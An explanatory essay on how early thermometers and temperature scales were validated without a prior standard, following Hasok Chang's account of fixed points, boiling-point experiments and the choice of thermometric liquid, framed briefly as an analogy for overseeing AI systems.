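# How temperature scales were established without a prior standard, and whether AI oversight can build trust the same way

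## The problem of checking the first thermometers

Nobody can see temperature directly, so every thermometer relies on something else that changes with it, such as the height of a liquid in a glass tube or the pressure of a gas. The scientists who began measuring temperature in the seventeenth century had no trusted instrument or settled theory of heat to check their devices against. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, reconstructed how they and their successors dealt with this problem in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, and later philosophers of measurement have taken up his account.

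People who oversee AI systems face a similar problem when a system's work is too hard for them to check directly and the only available checker is another system that nobody has fully checked. They might want to know how thermometer makers came to trust their instruments, and whether the same method would work for AI.

A liquid thermometer of the ordinary kind gets its numbers in two steps. The maker marks where the liquid stands in melting ice and where it stands in boiling water, and calls these marks 0 and 100. The maker then divides the distance between them into a hundred equal parts. Any two thermometers made this way must agree at 0 and at 100, but nothing forces them to agree anywhere else. Chang compares three liquids, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on his book, reproduces the figures:

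| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer 26. All three work properly and were made the same way, but their liquids expand differently. As the mercury reading rises in four equal steps of 25, the water reading rises by 5, then 21, then 31, then 43. Someone who trusts mercury will conclude that water expands very little when cold and a great deal when hot. Someone who trusts water can fit the same readings by concluding that mercury expands quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

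### The problem of nomic measurement

Chang calls the general difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" comes from the Greek word for law). It has four steps:

1. An observer wants to measure a quantity X, here temperature.
2. The observer cannot perceive X directly, and so infers it from something visible, Y, here the height of the liquid.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y, written X = f(Y).
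4. Experiment cannot establish the form of f, because that would take values of both Y and X, and values of X are exactly what the observer does not yet have.

For the ordinary thermometer the law is easy to write down. If *h* is the height of the liquid, and *h*₀ and *h*₁₀₀ are its heights at the two marks, the reading is

*t* = 100 × (*h* − *h*₀) / (*h*₁₀₀ − *h*₀).

This reading equals the temperature only if the height rises in a straight line with temperature. The two marks cannot show that it does, because a curve could pass through the same two points. A third bath known to be exactly halfway in temperature between ice and boiling water would test this, but identifying such a bath requires an accurate thermometer.

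In a 2024-style retelling of how he came to the subject one might expect a clever way round this.

(Correction: please delete the sentence just above, which begins "In a 2024-style retelling". It is a drafting error, and the section continues from here.)

In *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, an interview on The HPS Podcast, Chang describes two ways to check a mercury thermometer that he considered and gave up. One is to plot the volume of mercury against the real temperature and see whether the points fall on a straight line, but nobody can know the real temperature without a thermometer they already trust. The other is to use a theory from thermal physics of how mercury must expand, but building that theory also requires a trustworthy thermometer.

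Testing one liquid against another does not help either. *The Problem of Coordination*, a 2025 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, explains why using the coefficient of thermal expansion, the fraction by which a liquid's volume grows per degree. Mercury's coefficient varies with temperature when alcohol is the standard, and alcohol's varies when mercury is the standard. The comparison therefore shows that at most one of them expands uniformly, but not which one.

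Using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated looks circular, because the thermometer itself works by expansion. Franklin and colleagues (1989), whose example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, judged the circularity harmless because the experimenter can calibrate the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which works on a different principle. Laboratories today can do this, but the first thermometer makers had no second instrument that anyone already trusted.

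### What the numbers on a scale mean

The three liquids give temperature scales that differ in fewer ways than it may seem, and the theory of measurement scales identifies the differences. In 1946, the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter but gives no numbers. It supplies an ordinal scale of temperatures, which gives only their order. For example, it can show that boiling water is hotter than freezing water. We could label freezing water 1 and boiling water either 2 or 500, because both choices preserve that order.

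On an interval scale, differences between readings are meaningful too. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, related by the formula °F = °C × 9/5 + 32. Warming from 10 to 20 °C and warming from 20 to 30 °C are equal steps, and both are 18-degree steps in Fahrenheit. Ratios between readings are meaningless because the zero is arbitrary. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit they are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6.

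A ratio scale has a natural zero rather than one chosen for convenience, so ratios between its values are meaningful. The kelvin scale is a ratio scale. The two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvin, so the hotter one is about 1.1 times as hot as the other. These ratios stay the same only if a new scale changes nothing but the size of the unit. In NYU's slides on the first chapter of *Inventing Temperature*, the difference between a ratio scale and an interval scale depends on whether temperature has a natural zero point.

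In the table above, all three columns rise together, so the thermometers agree about order. (Water is unreliable even for this near its freezing point, since it shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C.) They disagree about intervals. By mercury, the step from the first row to the second equals the step from the fourth to the fifth. By water, the later step is more than eight times the earlier one. A conversion formula like the one for Fahrenheit can't reconcile them, because any formula *ax* + *b* that sends 0 to 0 and 100 to 100 must have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which leaves every reading unchanged. The makers had good grounds for the order of temperatures on their scales, but not for the sizes of the intervals.

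### Four responses to the disagreement

Chang distinguishes four attitudes to this problem. An operationalist holds that each type of thermometer defines its own quantity. The physicist Percy Bridgman stated this view most boldly in 1927, when he wrote that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations". For him, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing light pulses were, strictly, two concepts. On this view, the 50, 44 and 26 in the table are correct values of three different quantities, so they don't conflict.

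This view has a serious drawback. If an operation defines the quantity it measures, it can never measure that quantity wrongly. The philosopher Carl Hempel also complained that the view multiplies concepts when science needs few and simple ones. Bridgman allowed one name for several operations as long as their results agree within experimental error, but a gap of 24 degrees between mercury and water is too large to qualify.

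One way to keep a single quantity called temperature is to treat the choice of standard as free. On this view, which Chang calls simple-minded conventionalism, any instrument will do provided everybody adopts it. In 1896 the physicist Ernst Mach gave a reason to think that no fact of nature determines the choice. A liquid expands uniformly if it expands by equal amounts over equal intervals of temperature, but nobody can say which intervals are equal before picking a standard. On this view, the question about mercury and alcohol has no answer that is independent of the standard chosen.

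If the choice of thermometer were free, physicists could adopt a water standard, but few would want one. Under sophisticated conventionalism, they can reject it because they should choose the instrument that makes the laws of thermal physics simplest. Henri Poincaré similarly argued that scientists' procedures for judging two durations equal reflect an unconscious preference for simple descriptions. But it is hard to say which laws count. A mercury standard makes mercury's law of expansion linear and alcohol's curved, and an alcohol standard does the reverse. Simplicity therefore has to be judged over many laws together, and physicists cannot write those laws down until they have measured many temperatures with some thermometer.

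*Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) adds a historical objection to conventionalism. Real standards tend to change gradually and build on earlier ones, whereas conventionalists treated the replacement of one standard by another as a sudden and arbitrary shift in usage. The designers of Coordinated Universal Time, the atomic scale that the world's clocks now follow, took care to keep it compatible with the older astronomical scales while reducing the uncertainty. Experiments also constrained the choice of standard. The nineteenth-century decision to base temperature on air rested on laboratory work by Henri Victor Regnault, who required that all thermometers of one type agree with each other.

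The realist says that temperature is an objective property and that at most one of the three instruments reads it correctly. Realists can point out that scientists talk about error and try to reduce it, which makes little sense if there is nothing for a reading to be wrong about. They can add that newer methods tend to improve on older ones, and that different methods often give similar results, as one would expect if they measure the same property. The table gives this last argument some support, since the alcohol and mercury readings are within 6 degrees of each other in every row, and an operationalist cannot explain why they are so close.

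Only the realist faces the full problem of nomic measurement, because the realist asserts that a true value exists but has no way of telling which instrument gives it. The other three responses either deny that there is a true value or decline to look for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that milder versions of the positions can coexist, since people may choose a method of measurement and, if they choose correctly, end up referring to a real property. This does not explain how anyone would come to choose correctly.

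### Epistemic iteration

Chang's answer is that investigators can begin without a secure starting point. They build a thermometer that neither experiment nor theory has shown to be correct, adopt it as a provisional standard, and use it to study how heat behaves. If the work goes well, they learn something that lets them improve the thermometer, and they use the improved version in the next round.

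Chang calls this epistemic iteration, a process that creates "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", for the sake of "certain epistemic goals". The goals are the qualities that scientists generally value in knowledge, such as accuracy, consistency, scope and simplicity. Chang deliberately leaves truth off the list. He allows that it may be the ultimate aim of science, but he denies that anyone can use it to judge progress. For example, a scientist who could compare each new thermometer reading with the true temperature would not need the new thermometer.

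NYU's *Inventing Temperature* slides on the book's closing chapters distinguish two results of iteration. In enrichment, the later stage refines the earlier one without contradicting it. Chang illustrates this with a bridge called Bridge Street Bridge. The town once had a single bridge with a single street running over it. As more streets appeared, people named that one Bridge Street, and as more bridges appeared, they named the original bridge after its street. The name looks circular, but each step made sense at the time. Adding numbers to a thermoscope is enrichment in this sense because it preserves the order of hotter and colder.

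Self-correction goes further, because the starting point is, in Chang's words, "actually altered in its content as a result of inquiry based on itself". He gives the example of a short-sighted man with scratched glasses. When the man takes them off, he cannot see the fine scratches, because he needs the glasses to see anything so small. If he puts them on and looks in a mirror, he can see the scratches through the scratched lenses. He has used a faulty instrument to find its own faults, and he can now have the lenses polished. This works because the scratches spoil only a little of what he sees, and it would fail if they covered the lenses.

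People did the same with their sense of hot and cold. They first accepted thermoscopes because the readings mostly agreed with what they felt, and later trusted the thermoscope over the feeling when the two conflicted. Elgin, in *Iterative Explication*, builds on Chang to argue that philosophers often sharpen concepts in this way, with each version improving on the last and preparing for the next.

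### The problem of coordination

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen treats this circularity as part of a more general problem, which he calls the problem of coordination. An equation in physics relates symbols such as T, for temperature, and p, for pressure. These symbols don't describe anything in the world until somebody links them to procedures for finding their values. For temperature, van Fraassen therefore asks two questions: what counts as a measurement of temperature, and what is temperature? Each answer seems to presuppose the other.

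A physicist today can begin with what temperature is, because thermodynamics defines it, and the definition settles which instruments measure it and what corrections they need. In the seventeenth century there was no such theory. People needed to know what temperature was to tell which instruments measured it, and they needed to measure it to learn what it was. Van Fraassen and Chang both hold that this circle is harmless, because people can refine the two answers together, a little at a time. It seems vicious only to someone who insists on a starting point free of all assumptions. Because their approach doesn't require one, Tal describes it as coherentist, meaning that it finds support in the way beliefs and instruments fit together. The makers of the first thermometers did have something to start from, which was their own sense of hot and cold.

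## From the sense of hot and cold to fixed points

### Trusting a thermoscope over the hand

Most people can put a few objects in order of heat by touching them, but touch can give contradictory answers. If someone holds the left hand in water at 10 °C and the right in water at 40 °C for several minutes, then moves both into a bowl at 27 °C, the left hand feels distinctly warm and the right distinctly cool. Tritsch revisits this demonstration, which physiology students know as the "3-bowls experiment", in *Temperature sensation*.

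A thermoscope in the third bowl settles at one level. In a common early design, a glass ball of air sat on top of a thin pipe whose lower end stood in water. Warming the ball made the air expand and push the water down the pipe. Devices of this kind appear in Hero's *Pneumatica*, published in Latin in 1575. Mareš (2016), in *Do We Know What the Temperature Is?*, suggests that the concept of temperature began when people noticed that such devices changed in step with what they felt as cold, cool, tepid, warm and hot.

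At first, people trusted the thermoscope only because the water in its pipe fell near a fire and rose in the snow, as touch led them to expect. Believing it over their hands about the lukewarm bowl therefore looks inconsistent, because it means rejecting the evidence that made the thermoscope credible.

Chang defends the choice with his principle of respect, which says that people who adopt a new standard should respect the old one but need not obey it every time. In passages quoted in NYU's slides on his first chapter, Chang says the new standard must show "sufficient agreement with the prior standard", by which he means that people intend to follow the old standard "as far as it is plausible to do so". He also says that nobody deduces the new standard from the old one or reaches it by simple generalisation, and that the two need not even be consistent.

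In the case of the bowls, we can't plausibly trust touch completely, because the two hands disagree about the same water. At least one of them must be wrong, whether or not we trust thermoscopes. The error also has a pattern, since each hand misjudges the water according to where it has just been. Anyone who rejects the thermoscope's reading has to say that one bowl of water is both warmer and cooler than it was a moment ago. Accepting the reading only requires giving up touch in a few such cases and keeping it in the many others where the two agree.

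The principle does not specify how much disagreement is too much. People would have discarded a thermoscope that ranked snow as hotter than fire, but many cases are less clear. People can also compare different kinds of thermoscope with each other. Mareš describes a test in which an experimenter puts two thermoscopes in the same bath, changes the heat of the bath, and plots one reading against the other. If the curve always rises, the two thermoscopes give the same order from cold to hot. A water thermoscope fails this test because its curve falls until about 4 °C and then rises.

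### The search for fixed points

A thermoscope lets its owner compare today's bath with yesterday's, but not with a bath in another city. Makers tried to solve the problem by copying a standard instrument exactly, but Mareš says this only partly succeeded. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman graduated his thermometers by his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

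Fixed points offered a better solution. If melting ice always has the same temperature, thermometer makers in London and Florence can each mark where the liquid stands in melting ice, and their marks will indicate the same temperature.

An investigator needs only a thermoscope to test whether a phenomenon is fixed. For example, they can put the same instrument in melting ice on several days and see whether the liquid returns to the same mark. If the liquid stands higher in a cellar in July than in January, the cellar is not a fixed point. The test requires no numbers, only a judgment of whether two levels are the same. It is better at rejecting candidates than at confirming them, because the thermoscope may have changed between trials. The liquid in early air thermoscopes that were open to the atmosphere, for example, also moved when the air pressure changed.

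NYU's slides list the fixed points that people proposed between about 1600 and 1771. The physician Sanctorius used snow and a candle flame. The Accademia del Cimento, a scientific society in Florence, used the most severe winter cold and the greatest summer heat. In 1688, Joachim Dalencé proposed freezing water and melting butter, or alternatively ice and deep cellars. Isaac Newton used melting snow and blood heat in 1701. In about 1727, John Fowler used the hottest water a person could bear with a hand held still in it.

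Each of these candidates had weaknesses. The hottest day of summer varies by year and place, and nobody can produce it on demand. Body temperature changes over the day and in illness, so a maker has to judge first who is healthy. Butter is a mixture of fats that softens over a range of temperatures, and the mixture varies. Deep cellars stay at a fairly steady temperature through the year, but that temperature differs between cellars. Philippe de la Hire and J. B. Micheli du Crest both used the cellars of the Paris Observatory, which few makers elsewhere could visit. Fowler's point depended on the same sense of touch that thermoscopes had shown to be unreliable.

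Thermometer makers could get ice and boiling water almost anywhere, at any time. Francesco Eschinardi proposed the pair as fixed points in 1680 and Anders Celsius used it by 1741, but other fixed points stayed in use for a long time. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1771 still gave congealing wax as its upper point. When the Royal Society of London appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, its members took the two water points for granted but were less sure that water always boils at the same temperature.

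### De Luc's boiling water

*The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s with two boiling points on its scale. About 204 °F is labelled "begins to boyle", and 212 °F is labelled "water boyles vehemently". George Adams, instrument-maker to King George III, made the thermometer and took the idea from Newton.

The Genevan physicist Jean-André De Luc, who also compared thermometer liquids by mixing hot and cold water, investigated the problem in a 1772 book. *De Luc's work on boiling*, a University of Cambridge page by Chang, describes his experiments. De Luc reasoned that bubbles form in the thin layer of water touching the hot vessel, and that this layer must be hotter than the rest. He defined "true ebullition" as this layer turning into vapour once it has taken up as much heat as it can hold. He wanted to know the layer's temperature, but the layer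 was too thin to hold a thermometer.

De Luc first let small drops of water fall into hot oil and estimated that the oil had to reach about 112 °C before they exploded into vapour. To check this on a larger body of water, he filled a glass flask and warmed it slowly in an oil bath. The flask's neck was only about a centimetre wide, so that little heat could escape from the surface. The water boiled in large, occasional bubbles while its temperature moved between 100 °C and a little over 103 °C, then settled at 101.9 °C. De Luc had observed superheating, as scientists later called the heating of a liquid beyond its normal boiling point without ordinary boiling.

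De Luc suspected that dissolved air was making water boil too early. When ordinary water warms, the air in it forms small bubbles. Water evaporates into these bubbles, which swell and rise, so the water looks as if it is boiling well before it truly boils. To remove the air, De Luc boiled the water, sealed it hot in a glass tube so that it left a vacuum as it cooled and shrank, and shook the tube to release more air. This water did not boil steadily until the surrounding oil reached 140 °C. However, he could not tell whether the water was as hot as the oil, and putting in a thermometer let fresh air into the water.

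De Luc had to remove the air from the water with the thermometer already sealed inside the flask. He shook the flask for four weeks and rarely put it down except to sleep, to do business in town or to do something that needed both hands. "I ate, I read, I wrote, I saw my friends," he reported, shaking the water all the while. The resulting water stayed liquid at 97.5 °C in a vacuum, where ordinary water would have boiled away. At normal atmospheric pressure it reached 112.2 °C before exploding into vapour.

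This agreed closely with his estimate from the drops in oil, but did not give him a better fixed point. Water without air did not boil steadily at any temperature, and ordinary water never reached true boiling as he had defined it. Chang finds six kinds of behaviour near the boiling point in De Luc's book, from the hissing of a kettle to explosion, and concludes that De Luc no longer knew which was true boiling.

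De Luc used a thermometer with a mark made in boiling water to show that water can be hotter than its boiling point. This is less circular than it may look, because the mark came from ordinary boiling, in which the temperature stays nearly the same. When the mercury later rose well past the mark in airless water, De Luc knew that this water was hotter than ordinary boiling water. That conclusion requires only an ordering of temperatures, which a thermoscope can supply. To get the exact figure of 112.2, De Luc also had to assume that the scale continued evenly above its upper mark.

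### What the Royal Society committee could correct

The chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish chaired the committee of 1776, whose seven members included De Luc. Its findings appeared in 1777 in *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society*, by Heberden, Planta and colleagues. The members tested thermometers by different makers in the same steam and found that the readings differed by up to 3¼ °F.

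They identified two main causes. The boiling temperature rises with air pressure, by 1.59 °F as the barometer goes from 29½ to 30½ inches of mercury, and makers had never agreed on a pressure for marking the boiling point. The committee chose 29.8 inches and printed a table of corrections for other pressures. At 29.03 inches, for example, the maker had to place the 212 °F mark about 1.3 °F above the observed boiling point, or 7 thousandths of the distance between freezing and boiling.

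The other cause was the mercury in the thermometer's stem. If only the bulb is in boiling water, the mercury in the stem is cooler and takes up less room, so the reading is too low. Mercury expands by about one part in 11,500 for each degree Fahrenheit. If a length of stem covering *n* degrees is *d* degrees cooler than the bulb, the error is about *n* × *d* / 11,500 degrees. If 180 degrees of the column are outside the water and 100 degrees cooler than the bulb, the thermometer reads more than a degree and a half too low. The committee's remedy was to surround the whole column with boiling water or steam.

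Other variations were harder to deal with. The thermometers read about 0.06 °F higher for each additional inch of water above the bulb, but the committee doubted that this was always true. Readings also differed from day to day at the same pressure. In steam, the differences were mostly within a quarter of a degree, but one thermometer exceeded this in three trials out of eighteen. The members wrote, "We do not at all know what this difference could be owing to".

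Their main recommendation was to hang the thermometer in the steam instead of in the water, inside a covered pot with a small chimney, as Cavendish proposed. In trials of this method, hard or gentle boiling changed the reading by no more than a tenth of a degree, and the depth of the water made no noticeable difference. Holding the bulb 3 inches or 21 inches below the cover of a tall pot also made no noticeable difference.

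Cavendish and De Luc disagreed about why this worked. The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* describes their dispute. Cavendish held that steam could not be much hotter than the boiling point even when the water was. He reasoned that as a bubble rises, water at its surface evaporates into it, absorbing so much heat that the bubble always touches water at the boiling point. De Luc replied in a letter of February 1777 that steam and water mix before the steam escapes, so each should affect the other's temperature. He also asked what would stop the steam from cooling once it had left the water. Cavendish could not calculate whether evaporation cooled the bubbles fast enough, and he had no good answer to De Luc's question.

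De Luc nevertheless suggested that they carry on with tests "without dwelling on causes". The report recommended steam and also allowed two methods that used boiling water, one of them De Luc's own. The committee could therefore agree on a procedure even though its two leading members disagreed about the theory behind it.

### Superheating in the nineteenth century

Later experiments made the temperature of boiling water look even less fixed. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.232 °C in a glass vessel and at 100.000 °C in a metal one. Adding powdered glass to the glass vessel lowered the temperature to 100.329 °C, and adding iron filings lowered it to 100.000 °C. He proposed that water sticks more strongly to glass than to metal, and that this holds back boiling.

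In 1842 the Genevan physicist François Marcet tested the idea by coating a glass vessel with shellac, to which water sticks less than to metal. The water boiled at 99.7 °C, as the theory led him to expect. He concluded that physicists had been wrong to treat a metal vessel as giving the lowest possible boiling temperature. Marcet also pushed water past 105 °C in glass that had held hot sulphuric acid, and others then tried for higher temperatures. The University of Cambridge's *The superheating race* gives the results:

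| Experimenter | Year | Method | Temperature reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcet | 1842 | Glass treated with sulphuric acid | over 105 °C |
| Donny | 1846 | Airless water in a special instrument | 137 °C |
| Dufour | 1861 | Drops of water floating in other liquids | 178 °C |
| Krebs | 1869 | An improved version of Donny's method | about 200 °C (estimated) |

Louis Dufour's drops of water touched no solid surface, so his result counted against Gay-Lussac's theory that water boils late mainly because it sticks to the vessel. Désiré Gernez later argued that water needs pockets of gas to boil, and Charles Tomlinson argued that it needs specks of solid matter. The experiments were hard to interpret because ordinary air carries dust and solid particles carry air.

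Chang doubted these old results until he repeated some of the experiments in a chemistry laboratory. He found that water's boiling temperature varied by about 3 °C between vessels and was lowest in metal. Water heated slowly by De Luc's method reached 103 or 104 °C, and water with its dissolved air removed reached 108 or 109 °C before it exploded.

The record temperatures in the table may make the boiling point look less reliable as a fixed point than it was. The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* distinguishes the temperature that water can reach without boiling from the temperature that it keeps while boiling. The extreme figures are all temperatures reached without boiling, and superheated water cools as soon as steady boiling begins. De Luc's highest reading during boiling was 103 °C. Experimenters could remove much of the remaining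 excess by using metal pots or adding chalk or charcoal. Often they needed no special care, because ordinary water full of air boils close to 100 °C in a slightly dirty or scratched pot.

### Steam and dust

Marcet also gave the strongest early evidence for the committee's choice of steam. Even when his water was above 105 °C, the steam leaving it was only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C.

Water in a closed space evaporates until the space holds as much vapour as it can, and the vapour is then called saturated. The pressure of saturated vapour depends only on its temperature. The University of Cambridge's *19th-century theories of boiling* compares measurements of this pressure by several scientists. At 50 °C, John Dalton found 3.50 inches of mercury, Jean-Baptiste Biot 3.49 and Victor Regnault 3.62. At 100 °C all three found about 30 inches, which is normal atmospheric pressure. Their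 agreement at 100 °C is weaker evidence than it looks, because thermometer makers had marked that point by boiling water at about that pressure.

If steam is saturated and at normal atmospheric pressure, it must therefore be at about 100 °C, whether it came from steady boiling, an explosion or quiet evaporation. By the late nineteenth century, the temperature that scientists called the boiling point no longer depended on boiling. (Later changes to the scale moved its value to slightly below 100 °C.)

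De Luc's question of why steam does not cool further after it leaves the water remained unanswered. John Aitken, a Scottish meteorologist studying the causes of fog, found in about 1880 that steam can cool further. He let steam into a large glass vessel of ordinary air, and much of it condensed into a dense white cloud. When he used air that had passed through cotton wool instead, no fog formed. The steam had cooled below its normal condensation temperature because there were no dust particles on which drops could form.

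Chang concludes that the temperature of steam is no more fixed by nature than that of boiling water. It looked steady because air on earth is nearly always dusty and nobody had thought to filter the air in the apparatus. He is less sure that dust explains Cavendish's results, because steam in contact with water may condense without dust. The committee's pot had boiling water at the bottom and a cover to keep air out, so the water surface may well have mattered more than dust.

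### Defending a fixed point

NYU's slides list three ways investigators protected the boiling point's status as a fixed point. They removed causes of variation when they could, for example by replacing glass vessels with metal ones. If they could not remove a cause but could measure its effect, they corrected for it, as the committee did for air pressure. They ignored small variations they could not explain and hoped these would go away.

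Ignoring a variation is the riskiest of the three, but the committee had some reason to do it. The day-to-day differences in steam were mostly within a quarter of a degree, while the makers' thermometers differed by more than three degrees. A maker who followed the rules would remove most of the error, even if the rest stayed unexplained. The committee also pointed out that a misplaced boiling mark has little effect on weather readings, because the error shrinks towards the freezing point. But a difference too small to matter in 1777, such as Marcet's 0.3 °C, could matter to physicists with better instruments.

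One could object that the boiling point is an artefact of this work, and that "water boils at 100 °C" may describe only what happens when people follow the Royal Society's instructions. The investigators chose the vessels, the pressure and the position of the thermometer, and they set aside results that did not fit. They even preferred a pressure of 29.8 inches partly because it put their boiling point a convenient three-quarters of a degree above De Luc's.

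Chang partly agrees, writing that if good fixed points do not occur naturally, "they must be manufactured". Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* warns that the word is misleading, because scientists learned how to arrange water, vessels and pressure so that the temperature stayed the same, rather than inventing the boiling point by convention. The committee could choose a pressure of 29.8 inches, but it could not choose whether steam at that pressure would give the same reading in deep and shallow pots. Its trials could have shown that the readings differed. Makers could not have turned butter or summer heat into a fixed point by agreeing to use it as one.

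Chang also argues that facts of this kind are robust. He places fixed points among the "middle-level regularities" of science, which lie between what people sense and the high-level theories that explain it. Theories change, and they affect how people interpret their sensations, but a middle-level regularity can outlast its explanation. For example, scientists went on using steam to mark thermometers while they disagreed about what explained boiling. De Luc explained it by water saturated with "fire", Gay-Lussac by stickiness, Gernez by gas and Tomlinson by specks of solid matter.

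Chang calls this robustness serendipitous because it depends on the air in ordinary water and the dust in ordinary air. Neither depends on anyone's theory of heat, so the fixed point could outlast the theories. But the fixed point holds only under ordinary conditions, which better purification can remove. De Luc's four weeks of shaking and Aitken's cotton wool both improved purity and made the temperature less steady.

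## Choosing between mercury, alcohol and air

Thermometer makers who followed the Royal Society committee's instructions could mark the freezing and boiling points consistently. They still had to choose what to put in the tube, because mercury, alcohol and water thermometers with the same two marks give different readings at temperatures between those marks. By the early nineteenth century, the three serious candidates were mercury, alcohol (which makers called spirit) and air.

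### De Luc's method of mixtures

Testing a liquid halfway up the scale requires a bath whose temperature is known without a trusted thermometer. De Luc, whose work on boiling appeared in the same 1772 book, made such baths by mixing hot and cold water.

He assumed that the hot water gives up exactly as much heat as the cold water takes in. Suppose a mass *m*₁ of water at temperature *t*₁ meets a mass *m*₂ at *t*₂, and *c* is the specific heat of water, meaning the heat that warms one unit of it by one degree. The final temperature *T* then satisfies

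*m*₁ × *c* × (*T* − *t*₁) = *m*₂ × *c* × (*t*₂ − *T*).

The *c* on each side cancels, which leaves

*T* = (*m*₁*t*₁ + *m*₂*t*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

De Luc used a scale with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water. Equal weights of ice-cold and boiling water should therefore settle at 40, and three parts ice-cold water to one part boiling water should settle at (3 × 0 + 1 × 80) / 4 = 20. The calculation requires only a balance and the two fixed points.

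NYU's slides on the second chapter of Chang's book reproduce De Luc's results. His mercury thermometer read 18.9 where the calculation gave 20, 38.6 where it gave 40, and 69.4 where it gave 70. The gap was never more than 1.4 degrees. For each 5-degree drop in the calculated temperature, the mercury reading fell by 5.3 degrees near the boiling point but only 4.6 near the freezing point, so by this method mercury expands slightly faster when it is hot.

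De Luc compared seven liquids at the calculated midpoint. The last column converts his readings to Celsius:

| Thermometer | Reading (80-degree scale) | Reading in °C |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated value | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Mercury | 38.6 | 48.3 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 | 47.3 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 | 46.5 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 | 46.3 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 | 43.6 |
| Spirit | 33.7 | 42.1 |
| Water | 19.2 | 24.0 |

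Mercury came closest to the calculated value, and alcohol was more than four times as far from it. De Luc declared that nature had surely given us mercury for making thermometers.

### The assumption about water

The specific heat *c* cancels only if it is the same on both sides of the equation, so De Luc had to assume that warming water from 5 to 10 degrees takes as much heat as warming it from 70 to 75. If water took more heat per degree when cold, a mixture of equal weights of ice-cold and boiling water would settle below 40 degrees, or above 40 if water took more heat per degree when hot.

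We can calculate how far the assumption would have to fail to change his verdict. If the specific heat of water fell steadily as water warmed, and was 13 per cent lower at boiling than at freezing, the mixture would really be at 38.6 and mercury would be exactly right. If it fell by 49 per cent, the mixture would be at 33.7 and spirit would be exactly right. No steady fall could make the water thermometer right, because the specific heat would have to drop below zero before boiling.

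Nobody could measure the specific heat of water at different temperatures without a thermometer they already trusted between the fixed points, so critics turned to theories of heat. Most of these theories treated heat as the effect of caloric, a substance that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, but caloric theorists disagreed about how bodies held it.

The English chemist John Dalton followed a theory that began with William Irvine. In this theory, the amount of caloric in a body equals its heat capacity multiplied by its absolute temperature, which is zero when the body contains no caloric. NYU's slides compare the body to a bucket, with its width representing heat capacity and its water level representing temperature. If the bucket narrows but holds the same amount of water, the level rises.

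Dalton pointed out in 1808 that hot and cold water take up slightly less space after mixing than before. He argued that this shrinkage reduced the water's capacity for caloric, making the mixture hotter than De Luc had calculated. Even a small change in capacity would have a large effect, because the temperature rise is proportional to the whole temperature counted from absolute zero. With today's value of absolute zero, a 1 per cent fall in capacity would warm a mixture at 50 °C by about 3 °C. Until someone settled whether the specific heat of water was constant, Dalton wrote, "it is of little use to mix water" at the two fixed points to find the true middle.

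René-Just Haüy, a French mineralogist, used a theory from Antoine Lavoisier and reached the opposite conclusion. Lavoisier's followers distinguished free caloric, which makes a body hotter, from combined caloric, which binds to its particles without affecting its temperature. Haüy held in 1803 that combined caloric causes a body to expand. In cold water the molecules are closer together and attract each other more strongly, so he thought more of the incoming caloric must go into separating them and less into warming the water. Cold water would then need more heat per degree, and De Luc's mixtures would be cooler than he had calculated.

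Haüy's objection threatened De Luc's choice more than Dalton's did. If the mixture's true temperature was above 40, every liquid in the table was further from it than De Luc thought, but mercury was still the closest. If it was below 38.2, olive oil was closer than mercury.

Later measurements showed that De Luc's premise was nearly right. The specific heat of water varies by only about 1 per cent between freezing and boiling, far too little to explain why his mercury read almost 2 °C low. Some of that gap probably arose because he also assumed that no heat escaped during the mixing. If heat was lost to the air or the vessel, the water was cooler than he calculated, and the mercury was more accurate than his figures suggested. De Luc and his critics could not have known this in 1808.

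### Laplace's case for air

Haüy's argument also gave physicists a reason to prefer gases. If attraction between molecules disturbs the relation between heat and expansion, a substance whose molecules are far apart should show the effect of heat with the least disturbance. In 1802 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac and Dalton separately reported that all gases expand by the same fraction when warmed by the same amount. This suggested that the expansion of a gas depends on heat and hardly at all on which gas it is.

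It does not follow that gases expand evenly. As Chang puts it, "Not all functions of one variable are linear!" In the 1849 textbook *A Treatise on Heat*, Dixon explained that Gay-Lussac and Dalton proposed different laws. Under Gay-Lussac's law, each degree adds a constant fraction *a* of the gas's volume at 0 °C, so one litre at 0 °C becomes 1 + *at* litres at *t* degrees. Under Dalton's, each degree adds a constant fraction of the volume already reached, so one litre becomes (1 + *a*)^*t* litres.

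Gay-Lussac's and Dalton's laws can both fit the same two fixed points. By Gay-Lussac's measurement, a litre of gas at 0 °C expands to 1.375 litres at 100 °C. At 1.1875 litres, halfway through that expansion, the temperature is 50 °C by Gay-Lussac's law and about 54 °C by Dalton's. Most physicists adopted Gay-Lussac's law, but the similar behaviour of all gases did not favour it over Dalton's.

The mathematician and physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to give such a reason in 1821 by deriving the law from caloric theory. He assumed that each gas molecule contains an amount *c* of free caloric and that caloric repels caloric. (Here *c* no longer stands for specific heat.) He also assumed that some caloric is always passing through the space between the molecules, and defined temperature as the density of this caloric.

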